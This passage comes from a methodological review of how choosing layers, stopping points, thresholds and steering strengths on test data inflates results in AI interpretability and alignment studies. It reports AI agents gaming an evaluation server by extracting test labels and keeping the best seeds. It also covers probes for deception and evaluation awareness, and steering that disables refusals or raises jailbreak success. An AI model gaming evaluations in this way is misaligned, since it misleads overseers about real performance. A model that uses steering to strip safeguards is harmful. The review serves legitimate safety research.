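| Search, up to 5 gates | 81.70% | 80.49% | −1.21 |
| Full circuit, thousands of gates | 80.28% | 79.17% | −1.11 |
| Compile, up to 10 gates | 79.57% | 78.17% | −1.40 |
| Train | 79.32% | 78.42% | −0.90 |
| Compile, up to 5 gates | 78.48% | 78.48% | 0.00 |

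The top five methods kept their order and the bottom three reversed, although Spanioli and David say that the order did not change. The bottom three were within about one point of each other in the first column and within a third of a point in the second, so the reversal has little practical importance. In the main comparison, the gap between the five-gate Search rules and the probe on all SAE features grew from 0.90 to 1.17 points.

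Comparisons on individual tasks changed more than the averages. The best ordinary probe beat the SAE probe on 17 of the 24 tasks when the researchers chose settings on test data, and on 21 when they used validation data. Switching to validation data lowered the ordinary probe's scores only slightly, probably because the only choice to redo was which of five classifiers to use. The SAE probe had therefore gained more from the test labels.

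*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, the study of brain-recording models, fits a logistic regression at every stage of a network, as studies of language models do. It found a larger effect when it repeated the choice of layer, with an average fall of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191 across 36 cases (six models on three datasets, each with trained weights and with random ones).

The study also tested whether a middle stage of the network is more useful than its output. Choosing the stage on test data will almost always favor a middle stage. The output is one of the candidates, so the best-scoring stage can never score below it, and any noise in the scores tends to put some other stage ahead. In 9 of the 36 cases, a middle stage seemed better when chosen on test data, but the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output. For a model called LuMamba, an advantage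 of 0.006 in detecting Alzheimer's disease became a deficit of 0.139. In four of the nine cases, the original advantage was below 0.01, so a careful reader might have ignored it anyway.

Validation data confirmed 11 advantages for a middle stage. The largest was 0.202, for a model the researchers had built themselves. The same network with random weights showed an advantage of 0.183, so most of this gain came from the network's design rather than what it had learned.

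### Why the effects differ

Most of the difference between the two studies comes from one small dataset. In the EEG study's detailed results, the average loss is 0.075 on the Alzheimer's dataset but only 0.016 and 0.011 on the other two, which concern imagined movements. The last two figures correspond to 1.6 and 1.1 points, close to the typical loss in Spanioli and David's table. (One of the EEG datasets uses accuracy and the other two use AUROC, so the overall average of 0.034 mixes two scales.)

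The Alzheimer's test set has 159 five-second windows of recording from just four people. Windows from the same person resemble one another, so the set contains much less information than recordings from 159 separate patients would. A layer that works well for the people in the validation set may not work well for these four. By contrast, Spanioli and David average their results over 24 tasks, 19 of which have at least 975 test examples.

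The effect of choosing on test data probably also depends on what is being chosen. A rule that can use 32 features can use all those available to a rule limited to the best 16, so neighbouring settings tend to give similar classifiers. Two stages of a network, however, can represent the same recording in very different ways.

The loss from switching to validation data also has two causes, and only one of them is inflation. Let T be a measured test score and μ the true score behind it. Suppose the test data select option o and the validation data select option v. If the two sets are independent, T_v equals μ_v on average, and the expected loss is

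E[T_o − T_v] = E[T_o − μ_o] + E[μ_o − μ_v].

The first term is the winner's curse. The second is any true quality lost because selecting on validation data gives a worse option than selecting on test data.

In the earlier example of 32 layers with real differences, the best layer on the test set had an expected score of 0.803 and an expected true AUROC of 0.766. Choosing the layer on a validation set of the same size also gives an expected true AUROC of 0.766, so the reported score falls by 0.037, all of it inflation. If the validation set is only a quarter as large, its standard error doubles to 0.06, and the chosen layer has an expected true AUROC of 0.746. The reported score then falls by 0.057, of which 0.020 is a real loss from choosing with too few labels.

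Spanioli and David's validation sets are much smaller than most of their test sets. When accuracy is 80%, its standard error is four percentage points on 100 examples and 0.6 points on 3,975. Much of their one-point loss may therefore come from imprecise selection. The settings chosen on test data may really have been slightly better, but a user with 100 labels would have had trouble identifying them.

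A small validation set also makes the result unstable. The EEG study twice measured how much pretraining, a model's initial training on a large collection of recordings, helped a model called LUNA on the Alzheimer's data. Several stages had nearly the same validation score, and the two runs selected different ones. The measured benefit was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other. Selecting on the test data gave 0.040, which is between the two. In this case, the results selected on validation data differ too much to be of much use.

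### When the validation data are too easy

Choosing a layer without test labels can also lead to a poor choice. Von Klinski and colleagues usually choose the layer with the highest AUROC on data held out from the probe's training set, and take the earliest if several tie. This rule selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes, which they moved to layers 22 and 36.

The first of these probes is trained in nearly the same way as Natarajan and colleagues' default, on identical facts that follow either an honest or a dishonest instruction. That probably explains the early layer. The two kinds of training example differ only in the wording of the instruction, so traces of that wording may be enough to separate them almost perfectly within a few layers. Many layers then tie for the highest score, and the rule picks the earliest. The validation data are properly held out, but the examples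 are so easy to separate that the scores can't show which layer would detect a lie.

The second probe uses the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" The next table gives the AUROC of both probes at both layers. In the main test, the model gives truthful replies under an ordinary assistant instruction and false ones under an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. In the stricter test, it gives both kinds of reply under the character instruction.

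| Probe | Layer | Data used to choose the layer | Main test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 4 | Held out from training set | 0.645 | 0.472 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 22 | Older role-play dataset | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Single question | 5 | Held out from training set | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| Single question | 36 | Older role-play dataset | 0.196 | 0.655 |

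Using the role-play data raised the first probe's AUROC on the main test from 0.645 to 0.862, a larger change than any the EEG study found between selecting on test data and selecting on validation data. Neither choice used test labels, so an evaluation that reported only layer 4 would have avoided oracle selection but still made the probe look much weaker than it can be.

However, the probe at layer 22 may score higher because it detects something other than lies. In the main test, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting which instruction the model had received. The stricter test removes this shortcut, and both layers score below chance on it, with layer 22 slightly worse than layer 4. The role-play data could have favoured a layer that represents the assigned character well.

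The switch lowered the single-question probe's AUROC on the main test from 0.470 to 0.196, so it did not give the probe the advantage that von Klinski and colleagues describe. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.804 on the main test but 0.345 on the stricter one, so neither the original nor the reversed scores work on both tests.

A validation set therefore has to be independent of the test set and difficult in the same way as the test set. Several researchers have proposed rules for choosing a layer without labels, but these rules can also fail if their criterion rewards something other than the property of interest.

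### Selecting and reporting on the same dataset

Language models can often tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, worries safety researchers because a model could behave well only when it recognises a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. They trained one probe at each of the model's 80 layers on each of six training sets, for a total of 480 probes.

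They then kept the layer with the highest AUROC for each training set, measured on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. The headline results are the AUROCs of those six probes on the same part of SAD, which range from 0.642 to 0.829. The study's main text mentions no split between items for choosing the layer and items for scoring the probe, so these figures are oracle-selected. The top-scoring probe was also trained on SAD data. Nguyen and colleagues recognised that such probes might overfit and calculated their results on other datasets both with and without SAD.

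The selection is unlikely to have created the main finding. The probe they used in later experiments scored 0.816 at layer 23. If each layer's score had a standard error of 0.03 and the errors were independent across 80 layers, luck would add about 0.07 to the highest score. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, which is more realistic for layers of one network, luck would add about 0.02. In both cases, the probe would still score far above chance. The published score may still be well above what a user would get on different prompts, since even a real peak at layer 23 on this dataset might not appear on another.

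The controls benefited less from the test labels than the probe did. Nguyen and colleagues compared the probe with random directions at the same layer, which reached an AUROC of 0.517, and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special characters, which reached 0.584 and 0.598. The trained probe was the best of 80, but the random control was not selected this way. A fairer control would draw a random direction at each of the 80 layers and keep the best one. It would probably score higher than 0.517, but probably not by enough to close the gap of 0.3.

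Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that evaluation awareness is most distinct in the earlier layers, because their four best probes came from layers 23 and 24. The agreement between four training sets makes it less likely that the peak is pure luck. But all four probes were ranked on the same SAD items, so the agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations. If layer 23 happens to do well on some of those items, it can do so with every training set.

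Their results on other datasets are more informative, since those datasets played no part in choosing the layers. They chose the probe at layer 23 partly because it transferred best of the six, so its scores on those datasets also have a selection effect, though a smaller one. They then applied it to four existing deception evaluations and classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. They didn't use those prompts to choose the probe, but the percentages depend on a threshold that also came from SAD.

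In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) took more precautions when studying probes that predict a model's errors beyond what its own confidence reveals. Carmichael shortlisted layers using one random seed, then chose among them using seven new seeds. New seeds protect against luck in fitting the probe, but not against luck in the evaluation text if the text stays the same. The luck in fitting was already small, since probes fitted to GPT-2 with different seeds gave scores with a correlation of 0.993. Two other checks in the study therefore matter more: a confirmation on a separate test split, and a comparison of the top three layers to see how much the choice among them could add. On GPT-2, the probe's correlation with the model's errors was 0.288 at layer 8, the best layer, and 0.282 at layer 11, so choosing between those two could have inflated the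 result very little.

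## Methods for tasks where no reliable labels exist

A team that wants a better deception probe can, with some effort, label 150 conversations. For other tasks, even a few reliable labels may be impossible to get. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, for example, people may be unable to judge whether the code is safe. The two main approaches to this problem are weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from an unreliable supervisor, and unsupervised elicitation, in which researchers try to get truthful answers from a model without any labels.

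Researchers can test methods for tasks without reliable labels only on tasks whose answers they already know. They hide the answers during training and use them afterwards for scoring. If they also use the answers to choose a layer or decide when to stop training, they remove part of the difficulty that the experiment should simulate. Held-out selection has the same problem, because a user would have no labelled examples of the task to hold out. The user could only select using labels from an easier task (transferred selection) or without labels.

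### When to stop weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues trained a large model on weak labels, which come from a small model and are sometimes wrong. They tested this on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. The ceiling is the large model's performance when trained on correct labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the gap between the small model's performance and this ceiling the large model closes when trained on weak labels. When a model of about GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, ordinary training typically recovered about half of the gap. In reward modelling, it usually recovered about 10%.

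The large model can learn the supervisor's mistakes as well as the task. With unlimited training data, it would copy its supervisor exactly and have a PGR of zero. When the supervisor was much weaker than the large model, test accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, so the result depends on when training stops.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting with plenty of data, that if training stops early, a large network fits every correctly labelled training example and none of the mislabelled ones. If 70% of the weak labels are correct, the network then agrees with 70% of them and is right about every training example. If training continued until the network agreed with all the weak labels, it would be right about only 70%. Someone who could see only the weak labels would see agreement rise from 70% to 100% and might think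 training was going well.

Burns and colleagues compared a model at the end of training with the same model at earlier stopping points, which they chose using either the weak labels or the correct answers. On language tasks, choosing the stopping point with the correct answers raised PGR by about 15 points over the end of training and by about 10 points over choosing it with the weak labels. In reward modelling, it raised PGR by about 5 points, a large gain given that ordinary training recovers only 10%.

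They called this rule "cheating" and wrote that it was not a valid method. They used it to measure how much the large model overfits to weak labels, which is a legitimate use of an oracle. They also noted that noise may slightly inflate the best test accuracy. Most of the gain probably reflects a model that was better at the earlier point, but a user without correct answers would not know where that point was.

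### Two training losses compared

The ordinary loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, measures how far the large model's answers are from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence loss, which lets the large model disagree with its supervisor. For a question x, it trains the model towards

(1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x),

where f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "true", f̂(x) is the large model's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.3 and the large model gives it 0.9. The ordinary loss pulls the large model towards 0.3. The confidence loss pulls it towards 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so it can go on answering "true".

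With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the benefit of using correct answers instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training. When the gap between the models was large, that benefit was about 15 points of PGR with the ordinary loss and about 5 with the confidence loss.

The table applies these gains to PGRs of 25% and 80%, on the assumption that both came from stopping on weak labels.

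| Labels used for stopping | Ordinary loss | Confidence loss | Lead of confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels for both | 25% | 80% | 55 points |
| Correct answers for both | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| Correct answers for the ordinary loss only | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Correct answers for the confidence loss only | 25% | 85% | 60 points |

Using the correct answers to decide when to stop training cuts the confidence loss's lead by 10 points, even when both losses get them, because the ordinary loss gains more. The confidence loss is so far ahead that this hardly matters here, but if its lead had been 8 points, it would have appeared to be 2 points worse. Comparisons that stop training this way are therefore biased against methods that reduce overfitting, which users without labels need most.

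### Choices in recent weak-to-strong studies

Some later studies fix the length of training in advance, so they don't have to decide when to stop. Lang and colleagues always train for two passes through the data. They also keep the default settings of OpenAI's weak-to-strong code and use the same values for their method's own four settings in every experiment, which leaves little room to tune the method to a particular benchmark.

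The method does need correct labels from another task. It uses them to train the large model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, then has the model label the questions it probably knows. The results depend on which task supplies the labels. On BoolQ, a reading dataset, the method scored 83.39% with labels from the ARC dataset, 83.20% with CosmosQA and 82.99% with Winogrande. The best rival method scored 83.33%, so the new method beat it only with the ARC labels. On SciQ, a science dataset, the new method beat every rival with each of the three sources.

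Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, also train in two passes, but their method depends on a threshold. The small model answers each question ten times, and they keep the question only if the most common answer makes up at least a threshold share of the ten. After training on these questions, the large model answers the discarded ones. Shi and colleagues add its more consistent answers to the data and train again from the original large model. The table gives the final results for Llama 3 on GSM8K, with the PGR for each accuracy.

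| Threshold | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.89% | 109.5% |
| 60% | 81.50% | 120.5% |
| 70% | 81.19% | 114.9% |
| 80% | 80.74% | 106.8% |

The paper's headline result is the highest PGR of the four thresholds, 120.5%. (A PGR above 100% means the model did better than the one trained on correct labels.) Ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only 7.2%, so the method works well at any of these thresholds. But the choice of threshold changes PGR by 14 points and accuracy by only 0.76. With 1,319 test questions, an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the order of the thresholds may be largely noise.

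The best threshold can also differ greatly between tasks. When Shi and colleagues added another round of training for a DeepSeek model, their best reported results used thresholds of 100% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH, a harder set of problems. On MATH, lowering the threshold from 40% to 30% produced six more correct answers out of 500, which raised PGR from 119.5% to 134.2%. They acknowledge that the best thresholds vary and leave automatic selection to future work.

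Wen, Qiu and colleagues deliberately made the heaviest use of test scores in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). They gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a score for performance gap recovered (PGR). Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

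Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted the labels by changing one test answer at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

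Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to the hyperparameters. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. One of the top methods, adapted to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system, gained half a point, which was within the noise. The discoveries were therefore partly real, but the 0.97 is a poor guide to how well they would work elsewhere.

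### Contrast-consistent search and its missing sign

Unsupervised elicitation doesn't use even a weak supervisor. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS gives the model each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both versions, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from each "No" version. Without this subtraction, the probe could simply detect the last word.

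The probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that gives both versions 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
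|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can't determine the probe's sign, that is, which of its two groups is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both signs on each test set and reported the higher accuracy.

Using the test answers to choose a probe's sign adds little to its score through luck. A useless probe on a test set of 400 questions would score about 52% on average instead of 50%. But knowing the sign is valuable, because a user who chose it by coin toss would average 50% however good the probe was. If the probe is right 70% of the time with the better sign, a user with 25 reliable labels would choose that sign about 98% of the time, but the method is intended for tasks where nobody has reliable labels.

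Choosing the sign again for each dataset can also hide inconsistency. If a probe with a fixed sign scores 65% on one dataset and 45% on another, its average is 55%, but reversing the sign on the second dataset raises the average to 60%. In the original tests, CCS averaged 71.2% over five models, against 67.2% for asking the models directly. Only CCS needed the test labels to choose its sign, because a model's own "Yes" already has a meaning.

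Burns, Ye and colleagues made most of their other choices without labels. They trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, and they used the last layer by default even though middle layers did better in some models. However, they balanced the datasets so that both answers were equally common, which requires knowing the answers.

They also proposed a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so the combined statement "A and B" is false. Whichever group the probe puts the combined statement in would then be the false one. This works only if the probe has found truth and the model can judge combined statements. They described the idea in an appendix but did not use it for their results.

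Instead, one method that Wen and colleagues' agents developed chooses the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels. It also picks the layer with the lowest CCS loss. Neither choice needs correct answers, although the agents used test scores to develop the whole method.

### Why a low loss can't identify the truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss leaves more than the probe's sign undetermined. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that detects mentions of animals, or one that follows a list of coin tosses, can therefore have a loss of zero.

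The theorem shows that such probes exist, not that training will find them. A real CCS probe is a simple function of the activations and may be unable to represent labels assigned by coin toss. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the probe tends to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and that nothing in the loss ensures that this feature represents truth.

Their experiments support this. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, while many of its training runs identified the added word perfectly. In another, the prompt described a character called Alice who always gives wrong answers about companies. On questions about companies, almost half of the runs predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct one. The runs differed only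 in their random starting point.

Choosing the run or layer with the lowest loss needs no labels, but it may select the clearest version of the wrong feature. Choosing with test labels would select a run that ignores Alice and make the method look reliable. A user without labels could not repeat that choice, so the labels would provide much more information than the feature's sign.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same difficulty with ordinary prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, unsupervised probes of one model were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. Someone with labels could choose that prompt because it scored best, but Farquhar and colleagues see no principled reason to prefer it when there are no labels.

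### A stress test from 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and other methods under less convenient conditions. In one test, they added a professor's opinion to GSM8K problems, endorsing the right or wrong solution at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Unusual punctuation changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

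The researchers used test labels or similar data to make two choices. For every probe, they took activations from the layer where CCS performed best on the unmodified GSM8K problems. For the fully unsupervised probes, they also chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC. They marked the supervised methods as ceilings, which makes clear that those scores depend on labels.

The choice of layer is oracle selection, or close to it, for the unmodified problems, and transferred selection for unrelated tasks such as judging political statements. This choice favours CCS over the other probes, which might do better at other layers. The supervised probe also uses the layer that suits CCS, so the ceiling it sets may be too low.

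The choice of layer matters more in some models than in others. Picking the best of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers might raise AUROC by about 0.02 through luck alone, as in the earlier example with correlated errors. Real differences between layers can be larger. When Burns, Ye and colleagues used misleading prompts with UnifiedQA, CCS scored 83.8% on activations from the part of the model that reads the input and 73.5% on those from the part that writes the output. But Farquhar and colleagues often got similar results at other layers of their largest model.

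Selection may explain some of the small drops in Canavan and colleagues' results, because it raises the score on the unmodified problems more than the score on the modified ones. Luck in the selection is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 10 points. Another layer might still be less affected by the professor's opinion. Searching all the layers with labels from the modified problems would show whether one is, but it would give an upper bound on performance rather than a method that works without labels.

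The unsupervised methods failed even when labels were used to give them a favourable sign, which mostly strengthens the study's negative conclusion. In one test, methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and 99% or 100% of the sequences in the training data were safe. The only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, which reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. Its sign came from those easy statements, so it outperformed the unsupervised methods without the help they received. With the 8B model, however, it reached only 0.67.

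A user could tune CCS in a similar way, by choosing the layer and sign that work best on easy statements. Canavan and colleagues already do something like this when they combine many probes, giving a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy statements about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. On political statements, some of these combinations followed factual correctness instead of political leaning, but they still made the same kind of mistake when classifying offensive comments. A layer that works for comparing numbers may likewise fail on the task that matters.

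Nothing would alert the user to such a failure. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They could use labels in their experiments to check whether a probe had followed the professor. In real use, without labels, the probe would still divide the cases into two groups with apparent confidence, and its mistakes might stay hidden until they caused serious harm.

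## Steering strengths and alarm thresholds set on test data

Researchers must choose a strength to steer a model and a threshold to turn a detector into an alarm. They can plot test results against either setting and report the best point on the curve. But a user has to fix the setting in advance, usually for prompts that differ from those in the test.

### Why too much strength breaks a model

Steering replaces the activations h at some layer with

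h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. If α is too small, the model's behaviour hardly changes. If it is too large, the text falls apart.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which the steered activations directly determine the next word. Steering multiplies each word's probability by exp(α·m), where m measures how strongly the vector favours that word, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The table shows an invented example with three possible words.

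| Strength | Word with m = 0 | Word with m = 1 | Word with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

Raising α makes a word more likely only while the word's m is above the probability-weighted average of m. That average rises with α and eventually exceeds the m of every word except those with the highest m. The probability of most words therefore rises, peaks and falls, and at high strengths the model keeps producing the same few words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words related to the target concept peak at higher strengths than other words, which leaves a useful range of strengths before this repetition sets in. They also tested their predictions on eleven language models.

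The best strength depends on the prompt. In the example, the word with m = 1 peaks at a strength of about 2.2. If the three words had started at 50%, 45% and 5%, that word would have peaked at about 1.2. A strength that suits the test prompts may therefore be too high for a user's prompts.

Steering can also do damage while the text stays fluent. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered models towards or away from behaviours such as power-seeking, then tried to trick them into answering harmful requests. On average, steering raised the success rate of these attacks from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who chose the steering strength by measuring only the target behaviour would miss this increase.

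### Many strengths and many layers

Researchers often search over layers and strengths together. For example, nine layers and six strengths give 54 options. Neighbouring strengths produce similar text, as do neighbouring layers, so luck inflates the best score less than it would with 54 unrelated methods.

Testing a range of steering strengths is a good way to describe how steering behaves. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried strengths from 1 to 10 on vectors built from different amounts of training data. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger ones kept improving at higher strengths. Comparing them all at one fixed strength would have hidden this. But if researchers report only the best score, and measure it on the same prompts they used to choose the strength, it is an oracle score.

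*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods at the same coherence score, 80, rather than at each method's peak. For each method, it searches for strengths that bring the text close to that score, then estimates how strongly the text would show the desired trait at exactly 80. Luck has less effect on this comparison because the strength is chosen by coherence rather than by the trait score.

### Strengths tuned on separate questions

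Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. They compared ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge with a vector built to control sycophancy. They built that vector with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses a difference between average activations, here on sycophantic and honest answers.

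They split 300 philosophy questions into a tuning half and a test half. They always used a layer near the middle of the network and tried eight strengths, four in each direction. For each vector, they chose the strength that moved the model's sycophancy furthest in the expected direction, compared with ten random vectors of the same strength. They used the most common choice from five tuning runs for three test runs.

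The separation was incomplete, because in each test run 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions also appeared in another run's tuning data. Kelkar and colleagues did not measure the effect of this overlap, which is probably small. The eight strengths were far apart, so a few shared questions would rarely change which one was chosen. CAA and the three main roles also all ended up at the same magnitude, 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B and 200 on Qwen 3 32B.

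The next table gives the results in two forms. The sycophancy score compares the log-probabilities of the sycophantic and honest answers. The rate is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers the sycophantic answer.

| Vector | Gemma, change in score | Gemma, change in rate | Qwen, change in score | Qwen, change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.879 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
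| Skeptic | −0.711 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.521 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.556 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

The paper's main result is that the three roles achieve 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen, as measured by the score, which also guided the tuning. Measured by the rate, they achieve 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The choice of measure therefore affects the comparison far more than a few shared questions probably do.

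The choice of roles also affects the headline figures. Kelkar and colleagues tested two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, but left them out of the average, partly because on Qwen they worked only when the model was steered away from them. Including both at their tuned strengths lowers the figures to 59% and 92%. The researchers report these roles in an appendix and acknowledge that narrowing the list afterwards gave them extra freedom.

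Steering also broke one model's output even though the strength was tuned on separate questions. For the Pacifist role on Qwen, the procedure chose a strength of 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over. The tuning rule was based only on sycophancy and didn't include a check on whether the model could still write.

### Limits on side effects

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into the selection. The benchmark compares five steering methods on three main models. It uses 40% of each steered dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and strength, and 50% for the final test. It discards any setting that changes the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1, measured by KL divergence.

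One of their tests steers models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, which measures how easily an attacker could disable refusals. The table shows the best validation scores for Llama 3.1 8B with and without the limit. DIM and ACE have no strength to tune because they remove a direction from the activations, whereas the other three methods add a vector.

| Method | With the limit | Without the limit |
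|---|---|---|
| DIM | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ACE | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PCA | 6.6% | 52.4% |
| LAT | 1.2% | 57.8% |
| CAA | 4.2% | 4.2% |

PCA and LAT appear almost useless for this task with the limit, but they disable most refusals without it. Applying the limit to one method but not another could therefore reverse their order, even with every setting chosen on validation data. None of DIM's settings met the limit on Gemma 2 2B, so the method has no result for that model.

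When Siu and colleagues removed the limit, the interventions had a larger effect, but unintended changes to other behaviours often more than doubled for interventions on refusal and hallucination. The test scores are accurate with or without the limit, but they measure interventions with different trade-offs between intended effect and side effects.

Some of the validation sets are very small. For hallucinations that contradict a supplied text, Siu and colleagues used sets of 20, 28 and 46 questions. The average of the three accuracies has a standard error of about five percentage points, so it can't reliably distinguish settings that differ by two or three points. Researchers may therefore choose a worse setting, but this doesn't inflate the test score.

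*LocUS* (2026) uses a stricter check on what the model can still do. It chooses one steering strength for each combination of method, model and task. A strength qualifies only if accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stays at 99% or more of its original value and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) at most doubles on Wikipedia text. Most of the paper's tables report MMLU accuracy on questions not used in this check, but a few report it on the full set, including the questions used for selection.

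*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tunes its settings on 30 synthetic examples in which a system instruction conflicts with a user's request, for instance over length or capital letters. None come from the two benchmarks used for testing, so this is transferred selection. This setup is closer to that of a user who can invent a few examples but has no labelled data from real use.

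### How much tuning inflates a steering result

Neither Kelkar and colleagues nor Siu and colleagues report what their methods would have scored with strengths tuned on the test questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) comes closest to measuring the difference, because it reports the effect of each chosen setting on both the data used to select it and fresh data.

Raj applied CAA to four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and resistance to being shut down, and steered each behaviour up and down. Raj chose the layer using validation questions, then chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed all settings.

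The three budgets produced 109 distinct settings with nonzero strength. On average, they shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.125 on the validation questions and by 0.124 on fresh ones. The validation and test sets are almost equal in size and come from the same sources, so choosing strengths on the test questions would probably have inflated the average effect by a similar amount, less than 1% of its value. The effects of individual settings changed more between the validation and fresh questions, by 0.019 on average, but some rose and others fell. Luck probably had little influence on which strengths were chosen because their real effects differed so much.

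The chosen strengths met the limit on side effects less reliably. With a limit of one point, 24 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had a usable strength. On fresh data, 23 of the 24 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings passed both checks, and with a limit of five points, 43 of 56 did.

The winner's curse can explain part of this, since some settings near the limit may have passed only because their measured losses happened to be low. Raj also required the lower end of a 95% interval to stay within the budget on all three benchmarks, so some failures may reflect imprecise measurement instead of real damage. Measuring side effects only on the questions used to choose the strength would have shown every setting passing.

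A setting that passes on fresh data can still lower accuracy on other benchmarks. With the three-point budget, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, which was not one of the protected benchmarks. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

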